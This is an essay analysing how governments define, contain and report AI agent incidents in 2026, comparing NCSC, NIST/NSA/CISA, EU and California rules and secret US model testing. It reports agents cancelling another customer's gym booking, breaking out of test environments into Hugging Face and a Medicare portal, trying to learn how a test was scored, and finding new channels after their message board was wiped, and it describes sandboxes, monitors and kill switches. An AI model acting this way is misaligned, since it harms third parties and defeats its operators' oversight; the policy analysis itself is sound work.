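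The agency also advised individuals to review and approve what their agents do. This could have worked if the agent had asked permission to remove a named customer from the list, but not if it had asked to "update waiting list position", because Andrew would probably have approved that. Reversibility was no protection, because the agent cancelled the reservation before discovering that it couldn't restore it. An agent would need to check whether it can undo a cancellation before making it, or treat every cancellation as permanent.

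A traditional threat model would have been far more useful to the company that wrote the booking software. Its engineers would have asked what a dishonest customer could do, and cancelling other people's bookings is an obvious answer. Preventing that would also have stopped Andrew's agent. The security approach therefore needed no changes to protect the system the agent broke into, even though the cause was misalignment.

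Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University told Information Age that the agent's conduct was a "textbook alignment failure", but that the real risk was "fragile infrastructure", because the flaw was there before any AI found it. The two explanations are compatible. Either better software or a better agent would have protected this gym's customers, and the better agent would also have protected the customers of other businesses with a similar flaw.

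In its notice, the Australian Signals Directorate mainly advised users to supervise the agent, online services to expect agents to exploit flaws "at speed and scale", and software developers to scan for vulnerabilities and authenticate their users. The software had failed to check what the customer was allowed to do, so authentication, which establishes who a customer is, was probably not the problem. The notice has no advice for the makers of the agent or the model, and it doesn't specify who should tell the removed customer.

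In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate asked for "strong model alignment" and safety testing as well as cyber security controls. The notice followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the solution to a test they were supposed to solve themselves. This is the clearest request for alignment from a Five Eyes cyber agency in these documents. But it was addressed to organisations thinking of adopting agents. Those organisations can choose a better-behaved model but usually can't train one.

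### The NCSC's August advice

In response to the summer's incidents, Britain's NCSC issued a statement on 4 August about models that had taken unauthorised actions and shown "human-like deceptive behaviour" (UK Defence Journal, *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*). It followed up on 20 August with practical advice on agents. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

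The NCSC asks organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and then work out what could go wrong. They should still do threat modelling, but it should cover the agent's own instructions and tools as well as the networks it can reach, and they should set "red lines" that the agent must not cross. The agent can therefore appear in the threat model as the source of the danger, which makes the exercise close to a hazard analysis.

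Several of the failures the NCSC guidance describes don't involve attackers. An agent lacks common sense and may interpret a goal "in literal or unexpected ways", according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. On a long task, the software may compress earlier text to make room for more, and an important limit, such as an instruction never to delete files, can get lost. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but warns against relying on prompts alone.

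It also warns against relying on the safeguards built into a model, because they can fail or an agent can get around them. Most of its advice is therefore about containment. Every agent should run in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what the agent can reach. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. Since an agent might find a flaw in the sandbox, organisations should use several layers of isolation and keep checking them.

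If something goes wrong, an organisation must be able to "pull the plug" immediately. That can mean stopping the program and cutting the agent's access to the network and the underlying model. Operators also need to know what they have stopped, as an accident with agents at OpenAI showed. Axios reported that researchers fixing a server outage there unknowingly wiped the agents' message board, and that within two days the agents had found another way to communicate.

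The NCSC also recommends that operators make an agent's activity easy for third parties to trace, for example by adding identifying information to the messages it sends. A gym that noticed strange cancellations could then find out whose agent was responsible and complain. The agencies' advice in May on identifying agents had mainly helped the organisations running them.

The NCSC's containment measures would work better against some kinds of misalignment than others. An agent without internet access can't break into another company, whatever its goals. But an agent that books gym classes has to reach the gym's website, so a list of permitted sites would have let Andrew's agent through. The NCSC also mentions proxies, programs that sit between an agent and a service and can inspect its requests. A proxy designed for the booking system could have allowed new bookings and held every cancellation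 for approval, but only if someone had thought of cancellations beforehand.

The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, and they may have the staff to run proxies and read logs. Andrew had no such staff. He told ABC he was sitting on his couch when he decided that booking classes was a chore. The Australian Signals Directorate has promised more guidance on using AI securely for people in his position.

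## How incidents without an attacker are defined and reported

In May the Five Eyes agencies told organisations to prepare for "agent compromise", a term that doesn't cover incidents caused by an agent nobody has compromised. The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October is about those incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands more escapes.

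Safety law covers some of the same events. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets out how. In California, a 2025 law called SB 53 covers the most advanced models. Unlike the American guidance, both laws carry penalties. But they define incidents mostly by the resulting harm, so an event can clearly be an incident under the American agencies' definition without either law requiring the company to report it.

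### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that breach a limit the operator imposed to define the task or keep people in charge. The limit can be implicit. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a database, and the agent gives itself administrator rights on the backup server. The company could treat this as a control incident even if it had never written a rule about the backup server. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

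"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies therefore exclude actions caused by prompt injection or by a planted backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model. In both cases the agent is following an adversary's instructions. If a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, that isn't a control incident either, because the criminal directed the attack.

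The exclusion makes sense in a definition, but an operator often can't apply it at first. Suppose an alert shows an agent sending customer records to an unknown address. The cause could be a hidden instruction in an email, a backdoor, or the agent's own choice. The operator might need days to find out which, and should stop the agent before then. Some cases will also be mixed. An attacker's text might tell an agent to open one file, after which the agent switches off a security check that the attacker never mentioned. The agencies say only that injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the second action could still count as one.

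NSA's press release defines control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A prompt-injected agent also acts outside its user's intent, so a reader of the press release would include the attacks that the guidance excludes. The same reader might leave out the backup server case, since nothing happened outside the company. Companies that want to count incidents consistently should use the guidance's definition.

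### Source and target

The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or information is the target, though one event can be both.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a model's weights | Yes | No |
| Hidden text in an email makes an agent leak records | Yes | No |
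| An agent breaks into another company's server to finish its task | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that its operator never authorised | Only if it breaks the law or a relevant company policy | Yes |
| The clinic's triage agent puts borderline patients in the routine queue to keep the urgent queue short | Probably not | Doubtful |

The new category is useful because a security team that looked only for breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability could miss the payment. It could also miss the agencies' other examples outside the cyber domain, which include agents that move physical machinery without authority or contact outsiders.

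Specification gaming like the triage agent's can do serious harm without counting as a control incident. The clinic authorised the agent to sort messages, and it sorted them badly. It did not exceed its task or get around the nurses, so it is hard to name a limit that it breached.

NIST had considered a wider category five months earlier. At the agency's May workshop on AI incidents, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) proposed separating attacks on AI, where AI is the "object", from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, where it is the "subject". Its examples of malfunction included specification gaming, hallucinations, and chatbots that encourage users' delusions or self-harm. The triage agent would clearly have qualified. The *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), from In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that the CIA helped to found, uses a still wider category, listing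 discrimination and user error as well as unauthorised decisions among unintentional failures.

By October the test for an incident had changed from harm to a breach of the operator's limits. A company can act on a breach before anyone is harmed, but a clinic that never set a limit on how long urgent messages can wait may have no incident to report. Raunak and Cihon's proposal would have counted that failure as an incident, but only after it harmed a patient.

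NIST may still fill the gap. Raunak and Cihon described two planned workstreams, one on attacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. In its November bulletin on the workshop report, NIST listed further work on sharing information about incidents and on how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. The workshop took place before most of the summer's escapes became public.

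### Near-misses

A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. For example, a firewall might block an agent's attempt to reach an outside server that the agent has no reason to contact. If the company records the attempt, it can check whether other agents have tried the same thing and whether the firewall would stop all of them.

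This is a much lower threshold than researchers usually set for losing control of AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If companies waited for failures that serious, they would have few cases to learn from. With the lower threshold, however, a company running thousands of agents could collect blocked attempts faster than its staff can read them, so it would have to decide which ones matter.

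The agencies tell each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave a common scale to future work. Until then, two companies could score the same kind of escape differently. A government comparing the reports would struggle to tell which escape was worse, or whether incidents across the industry were becoming more serious.

### Five stages and ten practices

The agencies arrange their advice in the order in which a company would need it.

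| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for anything unexpected<br>4. Check that the monitors work, and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence<br>6. Limit the damage and stop the agent |
| Recover | 7. Test and improve containment before agents run again |
| Report | 8. Work with those the incident affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Publish what others can learn from |

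The technical controls are mostly familiar from other security guidance. They include limits on access and communication, clear task instructions, automatic enforcement, and a fast way to stop an agent. The agencies tell developers to design these controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. In effect, the developer treats its own agent as a skilled intruder in the threat model, as the British institute's control researchers do.

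The agencies advise companies to test these controls with both people and AI before relying on them, but would allow AI testers only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. Johnson reports that the agencies also caution companies against relying solely on AI to monitor other AI. That would be a big change for the industry. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because the agents generate more data than people can read.

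The advice on readiness covers drills, outside auditors and channels through which third parties can report incidents. Johnson says some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic already depend too much on a few little-known organisations such as METR, and ask why they don't use established incident response firms. Those firms would know how to preserve evidence and trace an intrusion, but would probably know less about why a model behaved as it did, so a developer might need both kinds of organisation.

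Incidents without an attacker differ most from ordinary ones in how companies recover. After a malware infection, a company can wipe the affected server and reinstall a clean copy. If nobody tampered with the agent, reinstalling it restores the same agent that caused the incident. Practice 7 therefore concentrates on containment, which has to be stronger before the agent runs again. None of the ten practice titles mentions changing the model, although a developer could retrain it after analysing the evidence under practice 5.

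Engineers shouldn't decide alone when to restart a project. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to help decide whether to pause or resume one, once they know the risks. An engineer who wants to finish a test has an obvious reason to restart early, though an executive with a release date to meet may have one too.

Shutting down more of a system than necessary can also be a mistake. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that standard incident frameworks, including NIST's, do not adequately cover AI whose reasoning nobody can observe or whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. An organisation that can't tell how far a problem extends may suspend its whole system. A developer may lose a week of testing as a result, but a hospital that had to switch off every agent at once could harm patients, so it would need to be able to isolate a single agent.

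### Who hears about an incident

The three reporting practices serve different people. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, describes reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that everyone can learn from failures. Practice 9 is mainly reporting and practice 10 is mainly sharing. Practice 8 is for organisations affected by an agent, which need to know quickly what it did to them.

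In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article for TechRadar, Parnes (2026) argues that those organisations are poorly served and describes victims as "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly unfair, because the agencies gave affected parties a practice of their own and told developers to open a channel for reports from them. But the agencies wrote mainly for developers, and a company whose server an agent has entered can't make the agent's developer follow practice 8.

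The victim also depends on the developer for evidence. If an agent enters a small company's file server during a test, the company may see only an unfamiliar login. The developer has the agent's logs and could tell the company which files the agent opened, whether it copied any, and which passwords to change. But the same logs could help the company sue. The developer's lawyers may well advise sharing as little as possible, and voluntary guidance gives them no reason to advise otherwise.

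American law does not yet fill this gap. A 2022 statute, CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once a final rule takes effect. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November 2026. Even after it takes effect, the duty will usually fall on the victim, which has to notice the intrusion first.

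A new reporting duty for AI developers would add to many existing ones. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites a federal count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. Of the 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, only three accept another agency's form. Healey argues that governments should first decide what they will do with a report, because that determines how soon they need it and what it should contain.

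On that reasoning, a single reporting deadline for control incidents would be a mistake. A government that wants to warn other potential victims needs a few facts within hours. If it wants to know whether a certain kind of training makes agents more likely to escape, it needs a detailed account but can wait weeks for it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the federal government needs to strengthen several capacities, including its ability to contain significant AI incidents. To contain an incident, the government needs a report while the agent is still running.

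### The EU's code of practice

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four systemic risks, even before any incident: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This can happen without an attacker, and the code lists misalignment and deception among the possible causes.

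Before placing one of the most capable models on the EU market, a signatory must assess these risks and decide whether they are acceptable, then report its reasoning to the AI Office. The October guidance has no equivalent, because the American agencies advise companies on running and testing agents and do not ask them to justify a release.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower than the code's account of loss of control. An incident or malfunction has to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

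- Death or serious harm to someone's health
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- Serious harm to property or the environment

Under the code, a developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report most other serious harm. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model moving its own weights out of the developer's systems. The Act's list of harms does not include such breaches, but the code's drafters evidently expected signatories to report them, since they set a deadline. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

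The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it reaches the market, an exemption that matters a great deal for the events of 2026. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act doesn't specify whether this covers an agent that escapes from a closed test and ends up in those conditions by accident. The code calls for signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, which suggests that they should report the escape. But the code can't extend the Act, so a developer could contest a fine.

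### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
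- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deception category is the only one that does not require harm, and it describes misalignment more directly than anything in the EU's list. It has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. Without this exception, a company would have to report every test in which it succeeded in eliciting deception, and might stop testing.

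Developers normally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public can't obtain the reports under California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

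| | October 2026 guidance | EU AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's limits | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Death, injury or catastrophe, or deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk |
| Recipient | Affected parties, government and the public | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; another authority if the danger is imminent |
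| Deadline | None that binds | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Publicity | Developers should share information publicly | No duty to publish incident reports | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary |
| Penalty | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

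The American guidance has by far the broadest reporting trigger and is the only one of the three that recommends that developers inform the victim, but it is voluntary. The EU and California can penalize developers for failing to report, but in most cases only after an agent has done a great deal of damage.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes combining a low threshold for incidents with a legal duty to report them. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to make a written case that it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. If a company had claimed that its agents could not leave a sandbox, a single escape would count as an incident, even if the agent did nothing afterwards. The proposal's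 weakness is that a model still in testing might not have a written case yet, and several of the summer's escapes happened in tests.

California's law offers another way to make federal guidance enforceable. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the document's reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then choose to follow the federal document, and would break California law if it chose to but did not comply. A later version of the October guidance could in principle become enforceable this way, if its reporting standards met that test and the Office designated it.

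### Two incidents from 2026

No one has reported an outside attacker in either of the following incidents. Both happened before the October guidance, so its column shows what a developer following it would have done.

| | October 2026 guidance | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Control incident: tell Hugging Face and government, and share information publicly | Probably a report within five days, unless the exemption for testing applies | Arguable, and only under the deception category |
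| Australian Medicare portal, June | Control incident, if nobody directed the agent to enter: tell the Australian government | Unclear | Probably no report |

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Australia's cyber agency had assumed they were trying to find the solution.

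This was a control incident on almost any reading. The definition depends on whether the operator directed the particular action, and OpenAI had told the agents to hack but had not told them to hack Hugging Face. It was also a cybersecurity incident, with Hugging Face as the target. Under the guidance, OpenAI would have told Hugging Face and the government, shared information publicly, and strengthened its containment before running such agents again.

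The code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, probably required a report too. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI would have had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. Whether the Act also applied depends partly on whether the models were already on the EU market. If only some were, the answer might differ between agents.

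The Commission would have had trouble punishing a late report in any case, because it could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Australia's cyber agency had responded publicly to the break-in in July, so a five-day deadline had probably passed before the Commission could impose fines.

SB 53 fits the case poorly. There are no reports of deaths, injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only as deception of the developer. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably would not apply, because the test measured hacking skills. But an agent that escapes a test environment through an unsecured route has not deceived its developer unless it also does something like falsify a report. California would also need to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the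 incident revealed poor containment, which it could fix.

California sued OpenAI in November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. That claim does not depend on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. It can also lead to a public judgment, whereas an incident report stays confidential.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

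If nobody directed the agent to enter the portal, this was a control incident, and the Australian government was an affected party under practice 8. The guidance would then have called for OpenAI to contact the Australian government directly, even if "notify government" in an American document means only the American government.

The EU's rules are much harder to apply. The portal is in Australia, and the AI Act mainly addresses risks in the EU, though its definition of a serious incident does not specify a place. The breach may also have been too small. Few people would call it serious if the agent read a few pages of statistics, but the case for reporting would be much stronger if the agent opened patients' records, even if it did nothing with them.

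OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident under SB 53, because nobody is known to have been hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. Any report would have gone to California's emergency services office. That office may pass reports to the state's governor and legislature or to the federal government, but the law does not require anyone to tell the victim.

The most important missing fact is when OpenAI found out about the breach. If the company knew in June, it waited at least 63 days (June 30 to September 1) to tell the government, more than four times as long as California allows for incidents its law covers. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, while going through old logs, it may have told the government promptly. Deadlines in both the EU and California start when the developer becomes aware of the problem, so a company that monitors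 its agents poorly gets more time to report. The October guidance includes better monitoring, but only as another voluntary practice.

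## What intelligence agencies keep secret

Governments receive incident reports and other information about AI that they don't publish. Cyber agencies also rely on intelligence they can't reveal, and in 2026 the US government kept even its terms for testing advanced models secret. Safety regulators have secrets too, but they normally have to publish and explain their rules.

### Classified warnings and closed groups

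Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts messages in which a foreign spy service discusses stealing a model's weights. If the agency published the messages, the spies would change how they communicate. It can instead brief a few of the developer's employees who hold security clearances. Everyone else gets a vaguer warning, perhaps that "state-backed groups are targeting AI developers". The warning may well be right, but readers can't tell how many messages the agency has or how clear they are.

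Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend that governments share more classified intelligence with AI companies, because no company can deal with hostile states alone. They consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked trusted systems for sharing threats and incident reports second in importance among the priorities. The team discloses that three of its members work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and could profit from some of the recommendations. The experts rated an open collection of security guidance as the most cost-effective project, so they did not favour secrecy in general.

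Security teams often exchange warnings in closed groups under the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender gives each warning one of five labels. In the example below, a developer has found criminals trying to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in calendar invitations.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who receive it directly | The developer tells three investigators which customer the criminals attacked |
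| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A rival developer gives the technical details to its own engineers |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients | The rival tells its customers to switch off calendar access |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | Security staff elsewhere learn to recognise the invitations |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A cyber agency publishes a warning |

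The labels have no legal force. If someone posts an AMBER report online, the group may stop sending them warnings, whereas someone who leaks a classified report can go to prison. The developer can also relabel the report CLEAR the same day it fixes its agent, but a classified document can stay secret for decades.

### How a safety rule is made

Before an American safety regulator imposes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, give its reasons and invite comments from anyone. For major rules, it also estimates the costs and benefits. It must answer significant objections when it issues the final rule, and people harmed by the rule can challenge it in court.

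Courts sometimes reject the reasons regulators give. In 1981 the American road safety regulator scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the regulator had not properly explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The judges could examine that reasoning because the regulator had published it. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its draft AI Act in 2021, and critics used the assessment's cost figures to argue that the Act would be too expensive.

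*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) contrasts the secrecy of American AI testing with how the government handles drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those areas, the government uses some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review.

The contrast is partly between law and advice. American agencies can usually issue non-binding guidance without asking for comments, whether they work on safety or security, but some ask anyway. The FDA publishes drafts of its most important guidance, and NIST's AI centre published a request for comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a public response to that request, recommends that the centre study when agents become able to keep themselves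 running online without a human operator.

Safety regulators also keep a lot confidential. The FDA protects manufacturers' trade secrets, the EU AI Office receives unpublished technical documents about models, and California won't release individual incident reports. Cyber agencies publish a great deal, including the guidance of May and October 2026, and in 2019 NSA released Ghidra, its tool for analysing how programs work, as free software. But manufacturers and their critics can read the rules the FDA uses to judge even a confidential application, while the rules for judging the most advanced AI models in the United States are no longer public.

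### American testing before release

On 5 May 2026, NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers want these versions because a model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it. The centre already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By the time of the May 2026 agreements, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs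 Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

The centre then became much less open. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

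Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish again. His letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), said the centre's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. In November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Outsiders can still comment on the methods in the centre's draft about measuring uplift, but they learn little about what it finds in the leading American models.

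The executive order that led to the pause also created a second testing arrangement, with NSA in the central role. The White House told NSA, CISA and the Treasury to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for the hacking abilities of AI models. NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order prohibits using any of this as a compulsory licensing scheme.

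Officials finished the detailed terms, called the framework, by the start of August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The public has learned the contents mainly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models and requires the government to store models in high-security environments, log who uses them, and involve officials from several agencies. The people who described the framework to reporters could find no clear definition of a national security risk in it.

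Companies outside the process had to guess whether the framework would apply to them, and allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. On 29 September, Trump met the heads of several large AI companies and then announced a voluntary safety pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), but the framework stayed secret.

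### The request for the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the US AI evaluation framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official telling reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

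Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

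The framework is seven pages long. Another seven pages are a draft executive order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early. The government withheld the messages partly because it took the partners' names from the companies' confidential customer lists.

The government cited national security, among other grounds, for withholding the framework, and wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet in August an official had referred to the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since then. American rules allow this even after someone has requested a document, but under stricter conditions. Outsiders can't judge whether disclosing seven pages of terms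 for a voluntary programme could do such damage. A judge could inspect the document privately, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's reasons.

### British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more than its American counterpart, though it holds back sensitive results. It has published its methods, long-term trends in what models can do, and the August report on its own agents' unsanctioned actions.

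Companies give the institute access voluntarily, so American policy can limit what it gets to test. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the institute reportedly lost access to new models from both companies in September, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph.

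| | NIST's AI centre | June 2026 framework | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The centre | Officials from several agencies, after NSA's director decides that a model is covered | The institute |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Often before release |
| Conditions | Developers may remove safeguards | High-security storage, with a log of who uses the model | Companies give access voluntarily |
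| What the public can see | Draft methods, and some model reports from before June | The executive order | Methods, trends and some results |
| What stays secret | Most findings since June | The framework, benchmark, threshold and names of trusted partners | Sensitive results |

### Which secrets are justified

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model on published test questions, which would make its score a poor measure of its abilities. NSA may want to include hacking techniques it has learned about through espionage, which it could hardly do in a public test.

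Companies may also be more candid in private. A developer that gives testers a model without safeguards is handing over something criminals would want. It may also tell the testers about weaknesses it would hide if rivals, investors or lawyers could read the results. These are reasonable grounds for keeping customer lists and raw results secret, at least until the developer has fixed any problems.

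Neither argument is a strong reason for hiding the framework. It should explain how a company submits a model, who may examine it and for how long, all of which the participating companies already know. The government could black out any sensitive details about secure storage and release the rest, though it told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out any releasable parts.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Suppose the benchmark has many tasks on office computers and almost none on the equipment that runs power stations. A model unusually good at attacking power stations could fall below the threshold, and nobody outside the process would know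 about the mistake.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments. Their staff already do secret work, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. NIST would also publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would put NSA under some outside scrutiny without exposing the tests. But the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

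Protect Democracy's main concern is accountability. It argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. The government could reply that a voluntary programme needs less oversight than a law, but developers may not feel free to refuse a review after what happened to Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models worldwide within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

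Secrecy also limits what researchers can learn. About six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and two independent groups published detailed accounts of what the agents had done and why the safeguards had failed. Other developers could use these accounts to check their own systems, but, as Protect Democracy points out, they can't find out whether the government tests models for the same failure.

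There is some reason to doubt that the framework tests for misalignment. The order calls for a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which measures how well a model can hack, not whether it hacks without being asked. A model that hacks poorly but regularly deceives its operators might never reach the threshold. Officials could have added tests for misalignment, but only they and the participating companies would know.

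### Agencies that also break into systems

NSA, ASD and GCHQ defend their own countries' systems and break into foreign ones, and these aims can conflict. Suppose that during its 30 days with a new model, NSA sees the model find a flaw in a router used all over the world. The agency could have the manufacturer fix the flaw, or it could keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on a foreign government. The United States and Britain each have a process for making that choice, called an equities process.

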